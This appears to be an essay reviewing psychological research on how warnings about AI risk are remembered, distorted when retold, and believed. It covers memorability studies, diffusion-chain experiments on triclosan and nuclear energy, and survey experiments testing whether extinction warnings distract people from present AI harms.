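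The argument is based on a standard model of recognition. Suppose someone is deciding whether she has seen a certain face before, and the face has a tattoo. If she has seen it, there might be an 80% chance that her memory contains a match for the tattoo. If she hasn't, a match can only come from some other face, and if one face in 100 has such a tattoo, the chance might be 1%. A match is then 80 times as likely for a face she has seen as for a new one, which is strong evidence that she has seen it. If half of all faces have brown hair, a match for brown hair is only 1.6 times as likely (80% versus 50%), which is almost no evidence. The tattoo is useful only because it is rare in that set of faces.

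To test this on people, Simpson and colleagues took photographs with known memorability scores and tried to reverse the ranking. Fifty students saw eight lists of 40 photographs. Each list included five test photographs, ranging from very memorable to very forgettable. It also included eight photographs similar to the most memorable one and none similar to the least memorable. The ranking reversed, with a correlation of −0.50 between the old and new scores. In further experiments with 450 students, changing the mix of images in whole collections also changed which kinds of image people remembered best.

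This is strong evidence that the surrounding set matters, but it doesn't rule out other influences. Eight lookalikes in a list of 40 is an extreme case. When the researchers built a collection of images that were closer to equal in distinctiveness, the images' features explained 27% less of the variation in memory, so they kept most of their predictive power. Simpson and colleagues attribute the remaining power to the difficulty of making images equally distinctive, which may be right.

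They tested only images, but the MIT experiment found similar results for sentences. People were more likely to mistake a new sentence for a repeat if they had already seen one with a similar meaning or one that shared an important word. A poster on the same experiment, *Meaning distinctiveness predicts sentence memorability* by Clark, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), reports that sentences were more memorable when they were unlike language in general and also when they were unlike the other sentences in the experiment.

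For a slogan, the surrounding set is presumably everything else people have heard on the subject. If so, a slogan should get harder to pick out as other people copy it. This is an inference, because these researchers did not test slogans or follow anyone through months of news. *False Memory of Grammatical Constructions* (2026) offers some support, reporting that people who have read sentences with one grammatical pattern later "recognise" new sentences with the same pattern more often than they do paraphrases. After enough warnings of the form "if anyone does this, everyone suffers that", readers might remember the pattern but be unsure which warning they had read. Repeating the original slogan would have the opposite effect, because people get another chance to learn it each time they hear it.

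### Impossible creatures

The anthropologist Pascal Boyer proposed that an idea is especially memorable if it breaks one or two of our basic expectations about a kind of thing and respects the rest. Researchers call such ideas minimally counterintuitive. A ghost, for example, can walk through walls but has beliefs and desires like any other person. A ghost that also knows nothing and can never affect the world breaks too many expectations, and people can do little with the idea.

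In *Cognitive templates for religious concepts*, Boyer and Ramble tested the theory that counterintuitive ideas are easier to remember. People in France, Gabon and Nepal read stories and then recalled as much as they could. They remembered counterintuitive items better than ordinary or merely odd ones. If the theory is right, warnings about AI should be fairly easy to remember, because a machine that wants something breaks a basic expectation about machines.

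Later experiments have given the theory less support. In *Memory for Expectation-Violating Concepts*, Porubanova, Shaw and colleagues (2014) gave 75 Czech and American students 48 two-word ideas to memorise. A third of these were impossible ("evaporating rabbit"), a third were possible but odd ("wooden bottle") and a third were ordinary ("galloping pony"). Two minutes later, the students recalled an average of 6.2 of the 16 odd ideas, 4.1 of the ordinary ones and 3.3 of the impossible ones. About a month later, when they had to pick the ideas out of a longer list, they recognised 8.2 of the odd ones, 6.7 of the impossible ones and 5.6 of the ordinary ones. The students now remembered more of the impossible ideas than the ordinary ones, though recognising ideas is also easier than recalling them.

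Beebe and Duffy, in *The Memorability of Supernatural Concepts*, suspected that people in the 2014 experiment had failed to understand ideas like "democratic skunk". They asked 100 people to rate how easy the ideas were to understand, from 1 to 5. The impossible ones averaged 2.1, the odd ones 3.6 and the ordinary ones 4.6. That is a fair objection to the 2014 experiment, but Beebe and Duffy's own three experiments still found no overall memory advantage for counterintuitive ideas. People did remember ideas better if they had a moral side or touched on existential anxieties, such as the fear of death.

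If people remember warnings about superintelligence well, it may be because the warnings are about everybody dying, and the strangeness of the machine may add little. The strangeness is also likely to wear off. Willard, Henrich and Norenzayan (2016), in *Memory and Belief in the Transmission of Counterintuitive Content*, found that people who habitually see human qualities in animals and machines were worse at remembering stories about things with minds, presumably because such stories surprised them less. They also describe earlier studies in which strange ideas lost their memory advantage once readers knew that a story was a dream or science fiction. Many readers already think of AI takeover as science fiction, and people who talk to a chatbot every day may no longer find a talking machine strange.

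### Paperclips

The best-known story about AI risk is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, from a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. He imagined a superintelligence whose main goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the whole Earth and then more and more of space into facilities for making them. The story illustrates two abstract claims, that a very intelligent system could have a goal people would find pointless, and that it could destroy us without hating us, because we were in the way or made of useful material.

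Few people would remember those two claims as easily as the paperclips, because concrete language is easier to recall than abstract language. In the early 1970s Ian Begg found that people recalled many more concrete phrases like "white horse" than abstract ones like "basic truth". The usual explanation, from Allan Paivio, is that people can store a concrete phrase as a picture as well as in words. Paperclips are also an absurd reason for people to die, which gives the story the kind of unusual meaning that helped in the MIT experiment.

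But people can remember the paperclips and misunderstand the point. The entry on the story at LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, now uses the name "squiggle maximizer". According to the entry, many readers thought the lesson was that someone might foolishly order an AI to make paperclips. Yudkowsky has said he meant that people might try to give an AI a sensible goal and end up with one that pursues something as arbitrary as tiny molecular squiggles. Careful instructions would solve the first problem but not the second.

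A good story also doesn't necessarily describe the greatest danger. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that things probably wouldn't go wrong in the familiar way, with a powerful, malicious AI taking its creators by surprise. In one of his alternatives, companies and governments hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure, until people can no longer steer. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, similarly argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. These accounts have no villain and no decisive day, and it's hard to think of an object that would make them memorable in the way the paperclip did for Bostrom's argument.

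Vivid detail can make people overestimate a danger. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, although every Californian flood is also a North American one. Each detail a writer adds to a scenario gives readers more to picture but makes the scenario less probable.

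### Two warnings, feature by feature

One can apply the film researchers' four measures of portability to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023.

| Feature | Book title (6 words) | 2023 statement (22 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Third-person pronouns (fewer is better) | One, "it" | None |
| "A" or "an" (more is better) | None | One, in "a global priority" |
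| Past-tense verbs (fewer is better) | None | None |
| Present-tense verbs (more is better) | Two, "builds" and "dies" | None, since the verb is "should be" |

The statement scores better on pronouns and articles, the title scores better on present-tense verbs, and they tie on the past tense. Yet hardly anyone would call them equally catchy. The title's biggest advantage is probably its brevity, and the film researchers deliberately removed the effect of length by pairing lines with the same number of words. The difference in length also prevents a fair comparison between the likelihoods of the six-word title and the 22-word statement.

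A fairer comparison is between the title and another six-word version of it, such as "If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies". This version has no third-person pronoun, and its likelihood is much lower because "superintelligence" is far rarer than "it". The rewrite therefore does better on both film measures, but a stranger who doesn't know the word "superintelligence" might well prefer the original.

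The word "it" refers to nothing in the title, so someone who hears the title without seeing the book can't tell whether it is about AI, a bomb or a virus. That may be an advantage in a bookshop, where a curious reader can pick up the book, but it is a disadvantage when people repeat the title elsewhere. The title also resembles "If you build it, he will come", a famous line from the film *Field of Dreams*, and the resemblance may help people to learn it.

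The title is the same length as the sentences in the MIT experiment, so the researchers could have used it. It would probably have scored well among 2,500 sentences from novels and news articles, since few of them would have had a similar meaning. It would have much less of an advantage in a list containing only warnings about AI.

The 2023 statement consists mostly of abstract words with many near-synonyms, like "risk" and "priority". Its most concrete words, "pandemics" and "nuclear war", come at the end, and a reader who remembers only those will have forgotten the subject. But the sentence also mentions AI and extinction, so anyone who repeats all of it passes on a claim that makes sense on its own.

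### Remembering, understanding and believing

None of these scores measures understanding. According to the McGovern Institute, one of the most memorable sentences in the MIT experiment was "These mosquitoes are — well, guinea pigs." People reliably recognised it, which they could do without knowing what it meant. Similarly, a person could recognise the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book every time without being able to say what "it" is or what conditions they attach to their claim.

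The form of a sentence can affect belief, at least a little. In 2000 the psychologists Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh gave students unfamiliar sayings that rhymed, such as "Woes unite foes", or versions that didn't, such as "Woes unite enemies". The students rated the rhyming versions as more accurate descriptions of human behaviour. The difference shrank when the researchers told students to judge the claim separately from the wording. Psychologists call this the rhyme-as-reason effect, and it is close to equivalence framing, because the wording changes but the claim stays the same.

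Petra Filkuková and Sven Hroar Klempe (2013) looked for the same effect in advertising slogans they had made up. People found the rhyming versions of commercial slogans more persuasive and trustworthy. When separate groups rated social campaign messages, however, both versions did well, and the rhymes clearly did better only when the same people compared the two. The separate-group result is more relevant to AI, because a warning is more like a social campaign than a commercial advertisement, and the public rarely sees two versions side by side. Neither of the AI texts rhymes, although "anyone" and "everyone" share an ending, and the rhyme experiments didn't measure how such a slight similarity affects belief.

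Strangeness may help people remember an idea, but it also makes the idea harder to believe. In their first experiment, Willard and colleagues gave 95 students short folktales in three versions: one ordinary, one with objects or animals that had minds, and one that broke the laws of physics. The students remembered all three about equally well, but found some versions much more believable than others. Across the first three experiments, counterintuitive content was less believable than ordinary content. *Counterintuitive Pseudoscience Propagates by Exploiting the Mind's Communication Evaluation Mechanisms* (Mermelstein and German, 2021) describes an experiment in which adults found statements like "a cactus that liked to sing" less believable but more interesting than ones like "a cat that liked to play with toys", and said they would be more likely to pass the strange ones on.

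A cactus and a cat are equally easy to picture, so concreteness can't explain the difference. Mermelstein and German suggest that people repeat a strange claim partly to find out what others think of it. Someone who tells a friend that AI will kill everyone may be doing the same, so people could spread the title widely while doubting it.

Willard and colleagues thought that belief in strange ideas depends more on what the speaker does than on the wording. They use the term "credibility-enhancing display" for an action that a person would be unlikely to take unless they held the belief, such as eating a mushroom after saying it isn't poisonous. In their fourth experiment, with about 70 students, such displays increased belief in counterintuitive science news. A researcher who gives up a well-paid job at an AI company to warn about AI may be more convincing for the same reason, even if the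 warning is hard to remember.

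## Retelling experiments: what survives when a risk message is passed on

People often hear a warning from someone who has shortened and reworded it. Psychologists study this with retelling experiments called diffusion chains, which work like the game of telephone. Frederic Bartlett, who pioneered the method, reported in 1932 that British participants gradually changed a Native American story to fit their own culture. Researchers have since used the method to study news about chemicals, nuclear power and house prices. No one seems to have published such an experiment on AI risk, though a small or recent one would be easy to miss.

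### The triclosan chains

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied conversations about triclosan, a widely used antibacterial chemical whose safety was in dispute. They ran 15 chains and analysed up to ten people in each, though only ten chains reached a tenth person because some people failed to turn up. The first person in a chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles from the first page of Google's results for "triclosan", which covered its benefits and suspected harms. The first person then talked about triclosan face to face with the second for as long as they liked, the second talked to the third, and so on. Only one participant had any prior knowledge of triclosan, and that person couldn't answer basic questions about it.

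The researchers coded the transcripts in two ways. To measure content, they listed 61 pieces of information that came up in the conversations, such as heart disease in mice, and noted where each one changed or disappeared along the chain. To measure alarm, which they call the "signal", two coders marked each sentence from the better-informed speaker as negative (triclosan is dangerous), positive (it is safe or well controlled) or neutral.

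Most of the content disappeared quickly. In a chain that the researchers present as typical, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information and the second repeated 13 of them. Only three reached the end, all distorted, along with two that people had added. Across the 15 chains, the losses were heaviest in the first two conversations. After that, each piece had about a one in five chance of disappearing at each step, so about half were lost every three conversations. Personal anecdotes survived no better than anything else, which is a little surprising because people remember concrete material well.

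The chains also became less alike. In the first conversations, an average of 53% of the information in one chain was missing from another, and by the tenth the average was 87%. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding and another on environmental damage.

Negative (alarming) statements survived retelling better than positive (reassuring) ones. On the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data, the number of positive statements fell to about 11% of its starting level by the tenth conversation, and the number of negative statements fell to about 24%. The ratio of negative to positive statements therefore more than doubled, although people at the end of a chain heard far fewer negative statements than people near the start.

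Speakers who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to drop more of the positive statements and keep more of the negative ones, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners seemed to move towards the message they heard. The change in each person's view had a correlation of 0.55 with the gap between the message and that person's earlier view.

That second figure probably overstates the message's influence. Both quantities are differences from the same earlier view, so random error in measuring that view makes them rise and fall together, even if the conversation had no effect. The experiment did not include a comparison group that heard no message. The earlier view was also about chemicals in food and cosmetics generally, because nobody had an opinion on triclosan yet.

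Moussaïd and colleagues conclude that people pass on their perception of a risk more faithfully than the facts about it. This holds in their data, but the perception is also easier to pass on, because a speaker who has forgotten all 30 facts can still say that the substance sounds dangerous.

### How a small bias could grow

The researchers then built a simulation to see what this kind of influence would do over longer chains. Each simulated person starts with a view of the risk between 0 (not dangerous) and 1 (extremely dangerous). The message is simply a number of positive statements and a number of negative ones, and its signal is the negative share of the total. The simulation repeats three steps:

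1. A person hears the message and moves part of the way from their starting view towards its signal. The experiment suggested 45% of the way, and the main simulations used half.
2. The person changes the message before passing it on. The higher their view of the risk, the more likely they are to add a negative statement and drop a positive one. The lower it is, the more likely they are to do the reverse.
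3. The next person hears the changed message.

(The formula in the paper has the signs in step 2 the wrong way round, so that worried people would add reassuring statements. The reported results only make sense with the rule given here.)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose everyone starts at 0.6, slightly on the worried side, and the first person hears a balanced message with ten negative statements and ten positive ones. Its signal is 0.5, so this person moves halfway from 0.6 to 0.5 and ends at 0.55. They then have a 55% chance of adding a negative statement and a 45% chance of removing one, which adds 0.1 of a negative statement on average. Likewise, the message loses 0.1 of a positive statement on average. The next person hears a slightly more alarming message, ends up slightly more worried, and changes the message a little more. On these averages, about 11 of the 20 statements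 are negative after 10 retellings, 13 after 20 and 17 after 30. After 37 retellings no positive statements remain, and people who started at 0.6 now end at 0.8.

The same group can also become calmer as it passes a message on. If only seven of the first message's 20 statements are negative, the first person ends at 0.475, just below the midpoint, and starts to make the message more reassuring. In the researchers' own simulations, most messages were strongly positive or negative after 50 retellings, and a neutral message in a neutral group could shift in either direction by chance.

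How far the message shifts depends on a debatable assumption in the simulation. Someone at 0.6 who hears a message with a signal of 0.6 still tends to make it more alarming, because 0.6 is above the midpoint. Moussaïd and colleagues describe people as altering a message to bring it closer to their own judgement, but if that were all they did, the message in the illustration would settle at 0.6, where everybody started. The researchers found no significant difference between the simulated and real results at the tenth position, but with so few chains of that length, quite different rules might have passed the same test.

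### Stress and dread

In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) studied a single step in the chain of retellings. About half of their 141 participants first gave a speech for an imaginary job and did mental arithmetic in front of two unresponsive interviewers in white coats. The others did a similar task with no audience. Everyone then read the six triclosan articles and wrote a message about them for another person.

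After reading the articles, the stressed group's concern about triclosan rose by 11 points out of 100, compared with 23 points in the other group. Their messages were also less negative, with 37% of sentences negative compared with 43%. The more a person's level of the stress hormone cortisol had risen, the less their concern increased. However, people who said they *felt* stressed were more concerned about triclosan, and those who had arrived feeling stressed wrote more negative messages. The stressful task had nothing to do with chemicals, and Popovic and colleagues suggest that people might become more alert to bad news when the risk itself causes the stress. With a frightening warning about AI, the stress would come from the risk itself.

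In the same experiment, the triclosan articles were already alarming. Coders rated 36% of the articles' sentences negative and only 9% positive. Of the sentences rated either negative or positive, about 80% were negative in the articles, 77% in the unstressed group's messages and 73% in the stressed group's. A single retelling therefore made the message no more alarming on this measure, which is the one used in the original chains. This means the original chains can't show that a balanced message becomes alarming.

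In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) started from balanced articles, with 21 positive and 21 negative statements on each subject. In seven of their chains, people passed on written messages about nuclear energy, and in another seven, about food additives. They chose nuclear energy as a "dread risk", a kind of danger that people see as uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and catastrophic. Human extinction caused by AI would fit all four adjectives.

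The nuclear messages became significantly more negative along the chain, while the food messages showed no significant trend. Jagiello and Hills conclude that dread speeds up this shift, but the two trends did not differ significantly when compared directly. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that messages about nuclear energy become more negative than that dread is the reason.

The experiment also tested whether reading the original articles would correct the message. At the sixth position each chain split in two, and the sixth person in one branch read these articles as well as the latest message. These people distorted far fewer statements than those in the other branch (20% against 61%) and added a lot of new material. But in the nuclear chains, their messages were still more negative than the first person's, and not significantly less negative than those of people who hadn't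 seen the articles. With seven chains, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. People who already knew more about the subject passed on a smaller share of negative statements, so learning about a risk early may work better than a correction later.

An earlier simulation also suggests that how much people read for themselves affects whether their views of a risk converge. In *Opinion Formation and the Collective Dynamics of Risk Perception*, Moussaïd (2013) gave 2,500 simulated people access to the same evenly balanced set of news items. They paid most attention to items they agreed with and ignored those they strongly disagreed with. When they mostly talked to their neighbours, they formed clusters with opposite views of the danger. When they also read a lot themselves, they converged on a view near the middle.

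### A framework and not a theory

Researchers usually place these experiments within the social amplification of risk framework, which a group from Clark University and the research institute Decision Research introduced in 1988. The group wanted to explain why the public worries a lot about some hazards that experts consider minor, and very little about others that experts consider serious, such as radon gas and smoking. In the framework, scientists, journalists, campaigners, officials and friends all act as "amplification stations", which strengthen or weaken the signals they receive about a risk. The public's response can then cause "ripples" such as lower property prices, new regulation or protests.

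Roger Kasperson, one of the framework's originators, reviewed it with three other researchers in *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler et al., 2022). They call it "a conceptual framework and not a theory" and report that some critics think it can't be tested and is useful only for describing events afterwards. Moussaïd found the framework too conceptual to simulate, so he supplied his own rules. The triclosan chains therefore support a particular account of how one kind of station works, and a different result would not have refuted the framework.

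Other critics object that the framework treats the experts' assessment as correct and the public's as a distortion of it. This objection matters for AI because experts disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. Researchers can measure whether a warning becomes more alarming when it is retold, but without an agreed estimate of the risk they can't tell whether the retold version exaggerates it.

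Kasperson and colleagues also changed a detail when retelling the two triclosan experiments. They describe both as being about social media, although one used face-to-face conversations and the other used written messages in a laboratory.

### What happens to a forecaster's confidence

None of the chains passed on a forecast. The closest evidence comes from *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, in which Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) asked 540 Americans to listen to short spoken forecasts about a city's house prices and a retailer's revenue, then pass them on by voice message. The speakers predicted either a rise or a fall, and either sounded reliable or admitted to being unsure. The people retelling the forecasts could win $20 if their message changed listeners' beliefs about as much as the original did. Another 1,510 people then heard either an original or a retold version.

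Nearly all the retold messages included the prediction, but only about a third included any information about its reliability. Listeners to the retold versions were 34% less sensitive to whether the prediction was for a rise or a fall, and about 90% less sensitive to whether it was reliable. In a later version of the paper, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2026) estimate that retelling lost more than twice as much information about reliability as about the prediction.

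Most people left out the speaker's confidence even when it was stated as a number. In a further experiment, speakers predicted a change of 8% or 10% and said they were either 90% or 10% confident. When people retold these forecasts, about 45% repeated the size of the change and only 25% repeated the confidence. Listeners to the retold forecasts were still 89% less sensitive to reliability than listeners to the originals.

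When asked, people could still say how reliable the forecast was, and they thought this mattered about as much as the prediction. But the reliability didn't come to mind while they were talking. When the researchers put a reminder on the recording screen to mention both, the gap between the two disappeared. Graeber and colleagues suggest that phrases like "I'm quite sure" are hard to recall because they all resemble each other, which fits the finding that people remember distinctive sentences best. They also found that, in a large collection of everyday British conversations, people asking for information almost never ask how reliable it is.

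Retelling made shaky forecasts seem more reliable and solid ones less reliable, and on average forecasts did not sound more certain. If the same happens with warnings about AI, a tentative warning will sound more confident as it spreads, but Yudkowsky and Soares, who are nearly certain of theirs, will come across as less sure than they are.

Chains of AI models also move texts towards the middle. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash pass texts to fresh copies of itself 100 times, with instructions to share the important parts. Ten texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hesitant to absolutely certain, all ended at moderate confidence. In a news story, hedges such as "likely to increase" typically vanished after one step. Unlike the people in the nuclear chains, the model also toned down emotional language. However, in *Large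 language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) found that ChatGPT-3 favoured negative and threatening content, much as people do. The two experiments used different models and materials, so it isn't clear why the results differ.

### Passing on a forecast about AI

The voice-message experiment gives good reason to expect people to leave out a forecaster's confidence the first time they retell a forecast, unless somebody asks about it. It is less clear what would happen to a p(doom). The confidence in "house prices will rise by 8%, and I'm 90% confident" is a comment on the claim, whereas the probability in "there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone" is part of the claim. People might therefore repeat that probability as often as they repeated the 8%, which more than half of them left out.

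None of these experiments tested whether conditions, such as "if companies keep using present methods", survive retelling. A speaker can drop a condition, like a confidence statement, and still have a complete sentence, but a condition is more specific and might be easier to recall.

It is also unclear whether a warning about AI would become more or less alarming as people pass it on. The triclosan participants knew almost nothing about their subject beforehand, while many people already have opinions about AI from films, the news and their own use of it. If people do bend messages towards what they already think, the same warning could become more alarming in a group of worried parents and more dismissive in a group of programmers who think the danger is hype.

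All of these experiments also began with material too long to repeat word for word. A six-word title is short enough to repeat exactly, and it could plausibly survive ten retellings even if the conditions attached to it were lost in the first.

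## Survey experiments: what people believe after reading about AI risk

People may not believe a warning even if it survives retelling. Survey experiments are the best way to test whether a text changes what people think, and several teams have run them with texts about AI. The largest set of experiments tested the common complaint that extinction warnings make people worry less about immediate risks, the harms AI does or could do now.

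### The distraction argument

In June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main complaints in the editorial. One is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other, which brings tech companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The other is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

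In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender called harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care "the real threat of artificial intelligence". They argued that companies publish pseudoscientific reports about existential risk that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and urged the public and regulators not to be misled.

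The argument was still current in September 2026, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, replied in The Intercept that such warnings conveniently let companies avoid addressing the damage their products already do. She found the timing suspicious, since people of different political views were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Her argument did not depend on whether the executives believed their own warnings. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the American cigarette makers who decided in 1953 to answer damaging research by asking for more research. He argues that when AI companies face regulation, they flood the debate with possible future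 risks. Some critics also call the warnings marketing.

Most of these writers focus mainly on companies, governments and the press. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) makes the clearest claim about ordinary readers, which is that catastrophe "sells too well" and makes misinformation, privacy hazards and algorithmic bias look trivial.

When *Nature*'s editors called the threat of AI to the whole species a distraction, they assumed that it deserves less attention than it gets. Price, a philosopher, thinks they were in no position to assume this. In risk management, the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price takes commercial aviation as a rough standard. It has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one accident per ten million flights, and he thinks AI that could threaten the whole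 species should be at least that safe. He partly blames the lack of a slogan. Every scientist knows "correlation is not causation", and Price proposes "big bang, low bar" as a similar reminder about risk. He accepts that time and money are limited, but thinks the same community should work on both kinds of danger.

It is also hard to show that the warnings caused the effects that critics attribute to them. Swoboda and colleagues note that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while extinction risk was in the news. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry, and some of the money could go towards reducing present harms. (One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.) Unlike these trends, an experiment on readers can separate cause from coincidence.

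### Five headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

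Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about immediate risks and the third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in style. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how significant they would be if they happened. The third experiment included all three kinds of rating.

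The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential disasters. On a five-point scale, their readers' ratings were higher than the control group's by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, a modest 6% to 7% of the scale's range. The third experiment also asked the question on a ten-point scale, where the difference was 0.31 points and the evidence for an effect was weaker.

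If the distraction argument is right about readers, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of immediate risks. The table compares those ratings with the control group's. Hoes and Gilardi report p-values adjusted for the number of tests because they had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, 69 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives.

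| Rating of immediate risks | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (adjusted p below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, including the only one that clearly passes the threshold. Reading about extinction may even have made people slightly more worried about AI in general.

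The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which only just misses the threshold. Supporters of the distraction argument can fairly cite it, because it is the effect that BMJ describes, in which present harms seem smaller beside annihilation. But when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in the third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11. Judging by its p-value, that result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, but not with a fall of 0.42. The experiments differed, since half the people in the second were British and each person in it rated one randomly chosen immediate risk, while people in the third rated all of them. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, although a very small effect is still possible.

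In the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of both kinds about equally. The scale may partly explain this, since someone who rates the impact of misinformation 8 out of 10 can rate extinction only two points higher.

### What the headlines couldn't test

A questionnaire about immediate AI risks, such as bias, also reminds people of those risks, so it may not show whether they would have brought them up on their own. When people retold forecasts about house prices, they usually left out how reliable the forecast was, although they could report it when asked. Extinction headlines could similarly keep people from bringing up bias in conversation without changing their answers to a question about it. Researchers could test this by asking people an open question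 about what worries them most, or by recording which articles they choose to read next.

Institutions could be distracted even if no individual is. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms, and then gives four of them to extinction. The committee now spends 40% less time on present harms, although every member may care about them as much as before. Editors have the same problem with a front page, and foundations with a budget. Kayser-Bril's version of the argument doesn't need the public to change its mind, because companies would only have to fill the agenda. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, count the headline experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leave open what happens to news agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

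The record from 2023 is mixed. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. Extinction warnings did not prevent that grant, but nobody knows how the order, the summit or the grant would have differed without them.

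### A whole article

Brief messages have had little effect on general support for AI. Bingaman and colleagues reported in 2021 that 58% of people who read no message supported its development, compared with 55% of those who read one sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity" and 59% of those who read one hopeful sentence.

In May 2024 a team at Georgia State University gave Americans longer texts, mock news articles of just over 400 words. One, headed "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", said AI would bring more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets through facial recognition and lessons tailored to each child. The other described AI's harms in the same areas, warning, for example, that students might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers. A control group read only a short definition of AI.

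On a seven-point scale, readers of the hopeful article expected AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and daily life to be 0.40 points better than the control group did, and readers of the warning expected them to be 0.80 points worse. When people weighed AI's benefits against its risks, the hopeful article moved them 0.24 points towards the benefits and the warning 0.67 towards the risks. The warning also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the hopeful article had no significant effect on it.

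The warning lowered readers' confidence in science's ability to solve problems by 0.22 points, a side effect campaigners may not want. It also made readers more likely to agree that scientists should understand all the potential problems before releasing more AI. The hopeful article affected neither view.

These effects are larger than those of the single sentences. But the articles, which used emphasis framing in its usual form, were about ordinary life, and each made several points at once. The results therefore don't show which point persuaded people, or whether writing about extinction would have worked better than writing about jobs.

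The comparison with the control group is also flawed because the researchers dropped people who spent less than 30 seconds on their article, but couldn't apply that rule to the control group, which had no article. The final sample had 829 readers of the hopeful article, 877 readers of the warning and 1,330 people in the control group. If impatient readers think differently about AI, removing them from only two of the groups will distort the results. Comparing the two articles is safer because the rule applied to both. Their readers' expectations differed by 1.2 points out of seven, which is large for a few minutes' reading.

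### Machines that "think"

Critics of AI hype object to its vocabulary as well as its subjects. Bender, for example, has argued that "hallucination" may suggest that a chatbot has experiences. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views.

The researchers recruited 900 people in the United States between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most of them read seven or eight pages of articles explaining either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems used by services like Netflix. People answered questions about AI before and after reading. The articles described the systems in either human-like or plainer terms. For example, nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do"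 in the human-like version, or "the mechanisms behind them" in the plainer one. This is close to equivalence framing.

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare the two kinds of language on 13 outcomes. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means that the data are ten times more probable if the effect exists than if it doesn't. Unlike an ordinary p-value, a Bayes factor can also provide evidence that there is no effect. The evidence favoured no difference on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

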